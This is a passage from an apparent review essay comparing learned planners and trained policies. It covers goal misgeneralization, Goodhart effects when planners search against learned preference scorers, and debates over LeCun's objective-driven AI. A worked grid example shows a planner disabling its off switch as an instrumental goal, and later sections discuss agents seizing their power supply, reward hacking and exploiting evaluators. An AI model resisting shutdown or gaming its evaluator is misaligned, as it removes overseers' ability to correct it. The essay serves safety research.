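In a small grid, the computed probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that walked to the goal's old location and 0.07 for one that had memorized a single route and got stuck elsewhere. The calculation needs a list of possible goals and becomes intractable in large environments.

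More varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was cheese near one corner, Langosco's agents kept relying on the location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

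*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that rare counterexamples may not be enough to keep training from producing a policy that pursues a substitute for the true goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals require different behavior in a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels. A policy that pursues the substitute is optimal in all other levels, so its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the optimum. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training that stops once a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum can stop at this policy.

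For example, with $\alpha=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, the wrong goal adds at most 0.01 to the average training loss, and training may never remove it. If the goals require different actions in 90% of levels after deployment, and the policy loses more than 0.5 in each, its average loss exceeds 0.45.

Their remedy is to train on the levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle have no shortfall anywhere. If training reduces the policy's largest shortfall to at most $\varepsilon$, its shortfall is at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, including those where the two goals differ. This requires access to such levels during training, with correct rewards. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind reduced misgeneralization compared with ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, but didn't eliminate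 it.

More recent work tries to predict which goal a policy will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents to pursue objects of a certain colour and shape in mazes, then measures which of two unfamiliar combinations they choose. The problem also occurs in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every training question was option A, and the model learned to favour that position. The paper looks in particular for cases where the model's written reasoning supports the correct answer but the model still picks A.

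### Whether planners can misgeneralize their goals

The search procedure can't learn a wrong goal, because it has no trained parameters. If a PETS-like system received the coin's coordinates and a formula for the distance to them, it would head for the coin wherever it was, as long as its predictions and search were good enough. The coin's position during training could bias the world model, but not the formula.

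A learned reward predictor has no such protection. If PlaNet trained on the original CoinRun levels, the character would always be both at the coin and beside the end wall when it received a reward. The predictor could fit this data equally well by recognizing the wall instead of the coin, and an accurate planner would then send the character past a coin placed elsewhere.

The closest evidence on what a reward predictor would learn comes from the value function that Langosco and colleagues trained along with their policy. They compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. This evidence is indirect because a value function is not a reward predictor, but both would learn from the same ambiguous levels.

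The policy and its value function had learned different wrong goals. When the researchers let the character pass through the end wall, it kept running right all 114 times it reached the wall, although the value estimate peaked just before the wall. Correcting a value function therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy trained with it is correct.

A planner that minimizes distance to a goal image can also miss part of the goal. LeWorldModel's latent states contained almost no linearly readable information about a cube's rotation. If the goal image shows the cube moved and turned, a planner could competently move it to the right place but leave it turned the wrong way. This resembles the CoinRun failure, except that the encoder has dropped part of the goal instead of replacing it.

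Planners that generate their own subgoals can also go wrong by planning toward infeasible ones. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses such agents. A separate feasibility estimator can reject these subgoals, which reduces goal misgeneralization even if the generator still produces them.

A wrong goal is easier to find and repair in a planner than in a trained policy. An engineer can show the planner's reward predictor pictures of a coin in the middle of a level, see that it predicts no reward, and retrain it on corrected examples. If the predictor is a separate network that reads a frozen latent state, retraining it leaves the dynamics model unchanged. In a policy, the same weights handle obstacle avoidance and goal choice, so the engineer has to retrain the behaviour as a whole. Searching hard for plans that a slightly wrong reward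 predictor scores highly is a separate problem.

### Rerouting, new goals and abandoned plans

A planner can look persistent because each search starts from the latest observation. If someone blocks the robot's path, the next search can find a way around, provided that the model predicts the obstacle's effect and the detour fits within the horizon. No part of the system has to recognize that the old plan has failed. A trained policy reroutes only if its training produced suitable actions for the blocked situation.

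When an operator replaces a planner's goal image, the next search uses only the new one. Similarly, PLDM switched from approaching a position to moving away from it when researchers reversed the sign of its cost function.

PlaNet starts each search afresh and doesn't keep its previous plan. Its recurrent memory carries information about past observations and actions to the next decision, but not the actions it had planned to take. Suppose a dot is halfway between two equally good targets, each five steps away. Random sampling decides which way it moves first. After one step to the right, the targets are four and six steps away, so the next search favours the right-hand one. This preference comes only from the dot's new position, so if wind blows the dot back to the middle, random sampling again decides which way it moves.

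Planners that use warm starts or execute several actions before replanning stick to a plan briefly, but this doesn't give them a lasting intention.

### A grid with an off switch

A planner can nonetheless pursue subgoals that nobody gave it. Suppose a robot starts in the top left corner of this grid and has to reach the target:

| Start | Off switch | Empty | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |

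At each step the robot can stay or move one square up, down, left or right. If it steps on the off switch, it shuts down and stays there. The planner scores each plan only by how many moves from the target it predicts the robot will be at the end, ignoring the switch. The direct route takes three moves, and the detour through the lower row takes five.

If the world model's training data has no examples of what the switch does, the model predicts that the robot will walk straight over the switch. With a horizon of three, the plan "right, right, right" has a predicted final distance of 0. The planner executes the first move, and the robot shuts down.

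If the model does predict the shutdown, the outcome depends on the horizon:

| Horizon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final distance if the robot steps on the switch | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Smallest final distance if it doesn't | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

At a horizon of one or two moves, the planner steps on the switch despite predicting the shutdown, because the switch is one square closer to the target. At three moves, stepping on the switch and going around it score equally, and at four or more the planner goes around. To avoid the switch, the planner therefore needs a horizon that extends far enough past it for the loss from being off to exceed the gain from stepping on it.

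The planner's choice also depends on the objective. Suppose the horizon is five and each move adds 0.75 to the cost. Stepping on the switch now has a total cost of 2.75, compared with 3 for staying put and 3.75 for going around, so the robot shuts itself down. The planner avoids the switch only if its model represents the shutdown, its horizon is long enough and being off worsens the score.

The same arithmetic can lead a planner to disable the switch. Suppose we remove the penalty for each move, close the lower row, and add a square to the left of the start with a lever that deactivates the switch when the robot arrives. The robot can reach the target in five moves, one left and then four right. The distances in the table stay the same, so a planner with a horizon of four or more moves goes to the lever first. Disabling the switch is an instrumental goal under the definition used by Everitt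 and colleagues, although the objective includes only the target.

Their result about changes to the reward function doesn't prevent this. A planner that scores predicted futures with its current objective is indifferent to being given a new one, but a shutdown changes the predicted states themselves. One way to make the planner indifferent to shutdown is to give it a world model in which the switch does nothing. This follows an idea by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who had agents act as if interruptions would not happen. The robot then has no reason to avoid or disable the switch, but it also won't try to avoid accidental shutdowns.

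A trained policy can learn to avoid an off switch if doing so leads to more reward in training, even if the policy makes no explicit predictions. It may keep avoiding the switch when circumstances change. If an operator gives a planner a new objective that being off would not hinder, the planner stops avoiding the switch at its next decision, whereas a policy may need retraining.

### Policies that learned to plan

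A policy network can learn to plan internally, so the contrast is less sharp than these examples suggest. The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) trained a recurrent network called DRC on Sokoban with ordinary reinforcement learning. DRC has no separate world model or search procedure, but it performed like a planner and solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move.

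Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained simple probes to read future moves from DRC's internal activity. One probe predicted the directions of box pushes with over 90% accuracy up to 50 steps ahead. Editing the activity to change the probe's prediction often changed the pushes too, so the network was using this information. The network sometimes walked in circles before an irreversible move, and its internal plan changed 60% faster while it did so. Six extra thinking steps at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%.

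In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether an engineer could replace such a plan. They built levels with a short and a long solution and edited the network's activity to favour the long one. When they edited the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random edits of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. The network also revised its plans when walls appeared or disappeared, so a policy can sometimes reroute much as a planner does.

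Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced part of the algorithm through the weights:

1. Some parts of the network, which they call path channels, each stand for a direction. High activity at a square means that a box or the player will move that way from there.
2. Learned filters extend these paths square by square, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The filters encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a world model.
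3. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases it.
4. Where paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the others.

When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of solved levels fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other channels. There were more path channels than other channels, but erasing an equal number of path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%.

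It is less clear whether this amounts to search. The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that DRC does not compare complete plans by their predicted value. The later study found that paths do compete, but the path that connected to a target first usually won, not the one with the best explicit score.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found something like a value function in the path channels that differs from the training reward. The reward penalizes every step, but the activity along a path doesn't reflect the path's length. The network usually takes short paths because they connect sooner, and the researchers could use this to make the network take a longer path. They conclude that DRC is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning.

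That result is strong, but it covers one kind of network in one puzzle game. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a few other settings, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. The goal of such a policy is also still harder to change than a planner's, because there is no formula or goal image to replace, although researchers can steer DRC toward a chosen path. A policy can also misgeneralize its goal without planning, so the CoinRun result is not evidence of internal search.

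### Policies copied from planners

Designers can also train a policy to imitate a planner, as Nagabandi and colleagues did with their MPC controller. MuZero also trains its policy on the results of its search.

A policy trained to imitate a planner doesn't inherit the planner's separate objective, so if that objective changes, the policy continues to imitate choices made under the old one. Copying can also introduce goal misgeneralization. Suppose a planner whose objective correctly rewards reaching the coin demonstrates CoinRun only in levels where the coin is at the far right. Its demonstrations fit "go right" just as well as "get the coin", so a policy trained on them could run past a coin placed elsewhere that the planner would have collected.

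## What happens when the objective is wrong

An engineer can replace a planner's objective at any time, but this helps only if a correct objective is available. A formula can specify running speed, but nobody has one for behaviour that people would approve of. Some robotics researchers therefore train a network on human comparisons and have the planner search for actions that the network scores highly. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured how this search affects the outcome people wanted. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimize for it.

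### Searching against learned preferences

The planner in these experiments does have a learned policy. Bakshi and Bose first train a network to imitate recorded behaviour, and every search starts from this cloned policy:

1. The cloned policy proposes the next 20 actions.
2. The planner adds random noise to make 256 variants.
3. It runs each variant in the simulator and adds up the rewards that a learned scorer assigns.
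4. MPPI combines the variants into one plan, and the robot executes the first action.

Gentle search here means an MPPI temperature of 3, and hard search means a temperature of 0.01.

The planner uses the true simulator, so a bad plan can't come from errors in a world model. Bakshi and Bose also ran the same search with the task's true reward, which shows how well the search does with a perfect scorer. Any shortfall from that result comes from the learned scorer.

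The scorer learns from pairs of recorded clips. If $\hat R(A)$ is the total reward it assigns to clip $A$, training fits the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(A)-\hat R(B))}}.$$

If the person can't tell which clip is better, training pushes this probability toward one half.

For two simulated robots, one running and one hopping, the scorer trained on 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons each. These comparisons agreed with the true reward in 73% and 64% of pairs. For a robot arm that opens a drawer or slides a plate, most labels came from a program designed to mislabel 12% to 14% of pairs. Bakshi and Bose also compared clips themselves without knowing the true rewards. One of them labelled 300 pairs for the drawer task, called 18% ties, and agreed with the true ranking in 97.6% of the rest.

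The table lists average true returns, with the number of successful runs for the arm:

| Method | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 (10 of 10) | 898 (10 of 10) | 1,111 (10 of 10) |
| Hard search, true reward | 980 | 396 | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 1,139 (10 of 10) |
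| Gentle search, learned scorer | 480 | 468 | 707 (18 of 20) | 851 (20 of 20) | 950 (20 of 20) |
| Hard search, learned scorer | 262 | 356 | 504 (11 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) | 436 (15 of 20) |

With a scorer trained on human labels, hard search cut the return on the drawer task by 76% compared with the cloned policy, and the drawer stayed closed in all 20 runs. Yet the scorers in these tests predicted 75% to 97% of held-out comparisons correctly, and this one was the most accurate.

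On hopper, hard search did badly even with the true reward because of the horizon problem. The robot often fell after the 20 steps that a plan covered. Using the learned scorer made the results worse. But hard search with a learned scorer helped when the arm had to open a window, raising the return from 295 to between 375 and 392.

### Why accurate scorers failed

The human labels failed because of the 55 pairs the person had called ties. When Bakshi and Bose replaced the person's answers with the true order of all 300 pairs, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Dropping 55 random pairs gave the same result. When they kept only the pairs the person could decide, the drawer never opened, even with those pairs in their true order. The planner compares 256 slight variations of one plan, so its scorer must be able to rank plans that look almost the same to a person. With the human-label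 scorer, the arm made its pulling motion about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

With synthetic labels, the arm instead moved to a corner of the workspace that never appeared in the recordings but that the scorer rated highly. The scorer's estimate for the whole episode rose while the true return fell. With human labels, both fell. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the optimizer's curse: at each step the planner picked a plan that looked good by chance, and the advantage disappeared when it replanned.

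Held-out accuracy did not reveal the problem because it measures performance on recorded clips. The drawer scorer with 500 synthetic labels predicted 88% of held-out comparisons correctly, but its scores for the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. The hopper scorer's correlation with the true reward was higher on the planner's proposals (0.66) than on recorded steps (0.08).

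The effect also appeared when an ensemble of five learned dynamics networks replaced the true simulator. Harder search with the learned scorer lowered the return from 377 to 255 on cheetah and from 842 to 650 on the drawer, while search with the true reward still beat the cloned policy. A scorer that used camera images predicted held-out comparisons about as well as the one that used the robot's state, but hard search with the image-based scorer opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

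### A bound on what search can gain

Bakshi and Bose prove how badly a planner can misjudge the benefit of searching. Suppose there are $N$ proposals with true scores $J_i$ and predicted scores $\hat J_i$, so the scorer's errors are $e_i=\hat J_i-J_i$. The planner gives proposal $i$ a weight of $w_i$ times an equal share. Let $\Delta$ be the true gain in average score over equal weighting, and $\hat\Delta$ the predicted gain. Then

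$$|\Delta-\hat\Delta|\;\le\;\sigma_e\,s,\qquad s=\sqrt{\tfrac1N\textstyle\sum_i (w_i-1)^2},$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $s$ measures how far the planner has moved from equal weights. The proof takes two steps. The difference $\hat\Delta-\Delta$ equals the average of $(w_i-1)(e_i-\bar e)$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that average to $\sigma_e s$. An error that is the same for every proposal does no harm, because it doesn't change their order.

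For example, suppose four plans have predicted scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The guaranteed gain is the predicted gain minus $\sigma_e s$:

| Weights on the four plans | Predicted gain | Distance $s$ | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% | 1.50 | 1.73 | −0.23 |
| 0%, 0%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
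| 0%, 13%, 33%, 54% | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.09 |

The last row is the best choice against the worst case. The main theorem gives the general form of its weights as $w_i=\max(0,(\hat J_i-c)/\lambda)$, where $c$ makes them average 1 and the temperature $\lambda$ satisfies $\lambda s=\sigma_e$. If the standard deviation of the errors is as large as that of the predicted scores (1.12 in this example), no weighting guarantees a gain, and the planner does best not to search.

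When all the weight goes on the top plan, $s$ is $\sqrt{N-1}$, so the guarantee gets worse as the number of proposals $N$ grows. With 256 proposals, $s$ is about 16. If the predicted scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the top one will be about 2.8 above average, so an error spread of only 0.5 allows a loss of about 5.2. This worst case requires the error to be concentrated on the chosen plan. Independent errors of ordinary size do much less damage.

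A second result shows when harder search starts to hurt. For MPPI's exponential weights, with $\eta=1/\lambda$,

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[J]=\mathrm{Cov}_\eta(J,\hat J).$$

As $\eta$ increases, the average true score rises only while true and predicted scores are positively correlated under the planner's current weights. A scorer may rank ordinary plans well but poorly rank the few it rates highest.

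These results cover only the choice among proposals at a single moment, not events beyond the planning horizon or the effect of averaging plans. MPPI executes an average of several plans, which can be worse than any of them.

### The safest fix, and what it costs

To apply the theorem, an engineer has to know how large the scorer's errors are on the planner's own proposals. Disagreement among five scorers underestimated this by a factor of up to 2.8, because scorers trained on the same labels share mistakes. Bakshi and Bose instead calibrate the planner in advance:

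1. Rank 100 pairs of the planner's proposals by their true quality.
2. Find the share $c$ of pairs that the scorer puts in the same order, and convert it to an estimated correlation, $\hat\rho=\sin(\pi(c-\tfrac12))$.
3. If $\hat\rho$ is zero or negative, weight all proposals equally, which amounts to not searching.
4. Otherwise, multiply the spread of the predicted scores by $\sqrt{1-\hat\rho^2}$ to estimate the error spread, and use the theorem's weights.

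If the scorer orders 60 of the 100 pairs correctly, $\hat\rho$ is 0.31 and the estimated error spread is 95% of the spread in scores, so the planner searches very cautiously.

This rule was the safest fix tested. Across five calibrations, every run on the drawer and plate tasks succeeded, but the planner kept only 86% to 94% of the cloned policy's return. With human labels, every calibration turned search off. The rule did improve on the cloned policy for hopper, 539 to 502, but it lost some of the benefit of search on the window task.

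The rankings in this test came from the true reward, which a deployed robot doesn't have. A person can rank the pairs instead, but can't reveal the scorer's mistakes if they make the same ones. When one researcher ranked the pairs and the scorer had learned from that researcher's labels, the planner searched too hard and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it succeeded in all 10.

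Labelling the planner's own behaviour helped more. When Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels for clips of it, the return of hard search on the drawer task rose from 504 to 834. Adding a penalty for disagreement among five scorers raised it to 975, above the cloned policy's 898. Without those clips, the same penalty gave a return of 801 with synthetic labels but only 261 with human ones.

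A planner like PETS or PlaNet would have no comparable fallback. In Bakshi and Bose's setup, not searching means roughly following a policy that already opens the drawer. Without a learned policy, the proposals start as random movements, and weighting them equally accomplishes nothing. Such a planner has to search hard to do anything useful, so it depends more on a correct objective. Bakshi and Bose also tried an optimistic planner based on the cross-entropy method, the search that PETS and PlaNet use. It was the strongest optimizer with the true reward, but with the learned scorer it scored only 68 on the plate task and never succeeded. Its performance still collapsed when they removed the optimism.

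The experiments used small networks and simulated robots, mostly with ten runs per setting, and the human labels came from two people. The results show that this failure occurs, but not how often it would occur with larger scorers and more labels. 2,000 synthetic labels were enough to make hard search safe on the drawer task but not on the plate task.

### LeCun's objective-driven AI

Yann LeCun, who co-authored DINO-WM, PLDM and LeWorldModel, argues that planning against an explicit objective would make advanced AI safer. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes an agent with six modules. As *ARYA* (2026) summarizes them, a configurator sets objectives, a perception module encodes observations, a world model predicts future states, a cost module evaluates them, an actor proposes actions and a short-term memory stores the state.

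The cost module contains an intrinsic cost, a fixed function that measures the agent's momentary "discomfort", and a trainable critic that predicts future cost. The critic is a learned value function, so the complete design goes beyond planners that have no such function. The safety argument relies mainly on the intrinsic cost. LeCun suggests it could include equivalents of pain and hunger, such as excessive force on a joint or a low battery, along with curiosity and social drives such as finding human pain unpleasant. To prevent drift toward bad behaviour, LeCun requires this function to be "immutable and not subject to learning".

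LeCun contrasts this design with language models, which produce an answer without searching over its consequences. Developers fine-tune them to behave well, but can't train them on every possible prompt. An objective-driven system would predict the result of each plan and compare it with its objective and guardrails before acting, even in situations it wasn't trained for. In a Paris talk quoted in *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design". Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compared this task to making aeroplanes safe through careful engineering and regulation. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) covered in April, he said that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous".

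LeCun has kept this position through the recent incidents with AI agents. In an interview for Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), he blamed poor oversight and leaky sandboxes for incidents such as OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". In Seoul on 12 October, he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, according to 박's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026). He also said there that fine-tuning can keep language models from giving dangerous answers.

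LeCun is right that a planner's objective is easier to replace than a trained policy's goal, but an engineer still has to work out what the objective should be. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, James Manyika of Google points out that search needs an objective, which may be unknown for general intelligence or science. LeCun answers that a system can be driven by curiosity, seeking out actions whose results it can't yet predict and learning from them. That objective is usable for improving a world model, but it doesn't specify what people want from the system. LeCun expects people to keep deciding what AI systems work on, even when those systems are better than people at solving the problems.

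### Byrnes's objection and Leventov's reply

Byrnes (2023) argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows how to write or train an intrinsic cost that would make a highly capable agent controllable or kind. LeCun's paper has only a few sentences on the question.

Some of the suggested drives could even make an agent harder to control. If an agent has a cost for a low battery and predicts that people may not recharge it, it can lower its predicted cost by gaining control of its own power supply. The planner in the grid disabled its off switch for the same reason. Byrnes argues that removing hunger, pain and curiosity wouldn't solve this, because many useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, also give an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.

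The social drives are meant to counteract this, but the paper doesn't explain how to compute them. Byrnes guesses at a method. People watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are feeling joy, feeling pain or praising the robot. The designers train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it, and add its output to the intrinsic cost.

If the robot strapped people into beds and kept them on heroin drips, and they deliriously thanked it for continuing, the network might give the scene a perfect score. The robot would be in human company, the humans would appear joyful and praise it, and nobody would be in pain. Byrnes considers some failure of this general kind likely, though not necessarily this one.

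Two learned estimates in the example could be wrong. The frozen network has to judge scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to estimate the future cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. The agent's search tends to find the errors in both, as it does with errors in a world model. Freezing the network keeps its mistakes from growing through further training, but doesn't remove them.

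Byrnes sees some promise in penalizing unfamiliar plans as a remedy, but expects simple versions to keep the agent from learning new things or doing research. Qu and colleagues noted a milder form of this trade-off for self-driving cars.

A commenter suggested that the cost function would read the world model's latent state instead of raw video, which might make it generalize better. Byrnes replied that people would then have to label latent states they can't interpret. These states would also keep changing as the encoder learned, while the cost function stayed fixed.

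Leventov (2023), in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes additions to LeCun's design, including an "Altruism Controller". This module records how much social drives, and drives such as gaining power or resources, normally contribute to a plan's appeal in each context. Saving energy may reasonably dominate when planning fine movements, but people's wellbeing should dominate when planning a day. If a plan depends unusually strongly on the self-serving drives for its context, the controller triggers new planning at a higher level or changes the settings of the module that proposes actions.

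Leventov also suggests adding critics that judge whether a plan meets human standards in ethics, science and other disciplines. He acknowledges that the controller could fail or the robot could tamper with it, and he isn't sure that a network can learn such abstract disciplines from examples. He notes that most other approaches to alignment offer no guarantee either. One commenter objected that the proposal gave no idea what code to write, even if only one person's opinions counted.

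The controller could catch some bad plans, especially if its errors differ from those of the original cost. But it would also be an estimate, and if the planner keeps searching until a plan passes, the search will also select for plans that the controller wrongly accepts.

### The case against searching for high ratings

Since 2022, some alignment researchers have objected more generally to any design in which an AI's aim is to find plans that an evaluator rates highly, whether the evaluator is a formula, a network or a simulated person. Their reason is the optimizer's curse, applied to flaws in the evaluator instead of the world model. A simple goal such as producing diamonds doesn't avoid the problem, because the system optimizes the evaluator's estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce.

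In one analogy, one child wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard, while another has come to value hard work itself. They behave alike at first, but as the first child learns more about his mother, he finds ways to raise her rating without working, and eventually he uses those instead. The second child can also make mistakes, but he has no reason to look for ways to fool his mother. Proponents of this argument therefore recommend training an AI to value the outcome directly, so that it considers a few sensible plans instead of searching all possible plans for the one with the highest rating.

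This argument applies even without reward tampering, because the search can find inputs for which the evaluator gives the wrong answer even if the evaluator is a calculation that nothing in the world can alter. But the argument doesn't apply to every use of ratings. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the most appealing one is using an evaluator, but isn't searching for whatever would produce the strongest feeling of appeal.

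Critics replied that trained values can be wrong too. If a trainer mistakenly rewards an AI for producing pictures of diamonds, the AI may come to value pictures and pursue them with all its ability. The CoinRun agent is a small real example. On this view, both designs need a reliable way to tell good behaviour from bad, whether the system uses it each time it plans or only during training. Proponents answered that a slightly wrong value does less harm than a slightly wrong evaluator, because the system isn't searching for flaws in the value. Critics doubted this, since a system with a wrong value would also search hard for ways to achieve it.

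Others pointed out that people will want the benefits of planning, so somebody has to work out how to make search safe unless it turns out to be unnecessary or everyone agrees not to build systems that use it. An AI that searches less might also lose to a competitor that searches more. Proponents replied that searching through every possible plan wastes effort, because the system then has to protect its evaluator against plans it could have left out. One critic added that an evaluator only has to be good enough that the system can't find its errors, and that it could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan.

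### What the robot experiments can settle

Bakshi and Bose's experiments are the most direct evidence on whether a fixed evaluator is safe to search against. Their scorers were frozen during planning, as LeCun requires of the intrinsic cost, but intensive search still found plans that the scorers scored incorrectly. The scorer with the most accurate labels produced the worst result. These findings support Byrnes's first concern, about the network trained on people's ratings, and the general argument that more search can lead to more exploitation.

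The same experiments also provide evidence that planning with an evaluator can work. Search with the true reward beat the cloned policy outright on four of the five main tasks, and on hopper when the search was gentle. A guardrail such as a limit on joint force may be simple enough to write as a formula, and nothing in these results suggests that search would defeat a correct formula. Even with learned scorers, engineers could reduce the damage by searching less or by labelling the planner's own behaviour. But these remedies assume that people can judge the planner's proposals, which becomes difficult if the plans are very complicated.

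The experiments didn't test Byrnes's second concern, about the critic, because the planner had no value function. They also couldn't show whether hunger or curiosity would lead an agent to seek power, because a robot arm that plans 20 steps ahead can't acquire resources or deceive anyone. When the arm failed, it left a drawer closed or a plate in the wrong place.

These results also don't show that trained values are safer. The cloned policy reliably opened the drawer, but it had learned from ten scripted demonstrations of that same task. To compare the two designs, researchers would have to train an agent and a planner on the same imperfect human judgements, then test both in situations those judgements didn't cover.

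## What world-model training tells a forecaster about agency

When a company trains a model that predicts robot movements or web pages unusually well, a forecaster may want to know how close it is to being an agent. An agent here is a system that chooses actions for their predicted effect on an objective and adjusts them as circumstances change. PETS, PlaNet and LeWorldModel are agents in this sense, and they show what engineers have to add to a predictor to make it an agent and roughly what each addition requires.

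### Four additions to a predictor

A weather model predicts tomorrow's rain but has no input for actions, so a search over its forecasts would have nothing to choose between. To turn a predictor into an agent, engineers need:

1. predictions that depend on the system's own actions
2. an objective that scores predicted outcomes
3. a search for actions with good scores
4. a loop that executes an action, observes the result and searches again

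To predict the effects of actions, a forecaster needs more than actions as an extra input. Suppose a model learns from street video that people carry umbrellas on rainy days. A planner whose objective is dry weather might then recommend leaving umbrellas at home. Training on recordings of random actions avoids this mistake, because the situation doesn't influence which action comes next.

Sometimes an existing model can already make the needed predictions. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a web agent called WebDreamer around GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that could describe roughly what a click would do.

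| Addition | Cost in published systems |
|---|---|
| Action-dependent predictions | PETS: under 17 minutes of simulated running. Robot arm with HWM: roughly 130 hours of robot recordings. WebDreamer with GPT-4o: no further training |
| Objective | a formula, a goal image or a written instruction |
| Search | no training. LeWorldModel: under a second per plan. V-JEPA 2-AC: 16 seconds per action |
| Loop | WebDreamer: about ten lines of pseudocode, plus access to a browser |

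The last three additions take little engineering effort, so anyone with access to a good predictor of the effects of actions can probably build a weak agent, one that pursues nearby goals in familiar settings.

Competent agency, meaning reliably reaching distant goals in many settings, requires much more. LeWorldModel has all four additions but rarely reaches distant goals on Push-T, and V-JEPA 2-AC, which also has them, never moved the cup or the box. Each remedy engineers tried worked well only on some tasks, so these experiments don't show a forecaster how much more is needed.

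### Whether agency needs reinforcement learning

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the most capable AIs will be agents trained with reinforcement learning, because "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems". A stronger claim would be that a system without reinforcement learning can't be an agent.

PETS is a counterexample to the stronger claim if "reinforcement learning" is used in the narrow sense. In the broad sense, the claim is true of PETS, but we learn little from it about how PETS was trained.

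*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) notes that even a language model trained only to predict human text can pursue a goal. If a program states the goal in the prompt, the model continues with what a person with that goal would probably write.

Gwern's actual claim is about the most capable systems, and it has more support. PlaNet learned better when its planner collected the data. On one task, a policy trained with reinforcement learning beat PlaNet's planner even when the planner used the true simulator. Learned value functions, which helped several planners reach distant goals, also come from reinforcement learning.

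But Graph Anchors reached distant goals in mazes without any of this, by searching for routes through old recordings. HWM roughly matched or beat large robot policies trained by imitation. On this evidence, competent agency needs some long-range estimate of progress, and reinforcement learning is one way to get it.

### The theorem that general agents contain world models

A second view is that a good world model is nearly an agent already. Richens, Abel and colleagues write in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an accurate world model "can be used to determine low-regret policies for any well-defined objective", meaning policies that do nearly as well as the best possible one.

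That is true if the search is good enough. But the main theorem in the same paper concerns the opposite direction, from agent to world model. It assumes that:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its dynamics don't change, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent sees the complete state. It takes a goal and the history so far as input, and its choice of action involves no randomness.
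- A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. "Go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher" has two subgoals.
- For every goal of this kind, the agent's probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible.

The agent's policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

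The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's architecture or training. Its proof shows how an observer can extract the probabilities by offering the agent bets.

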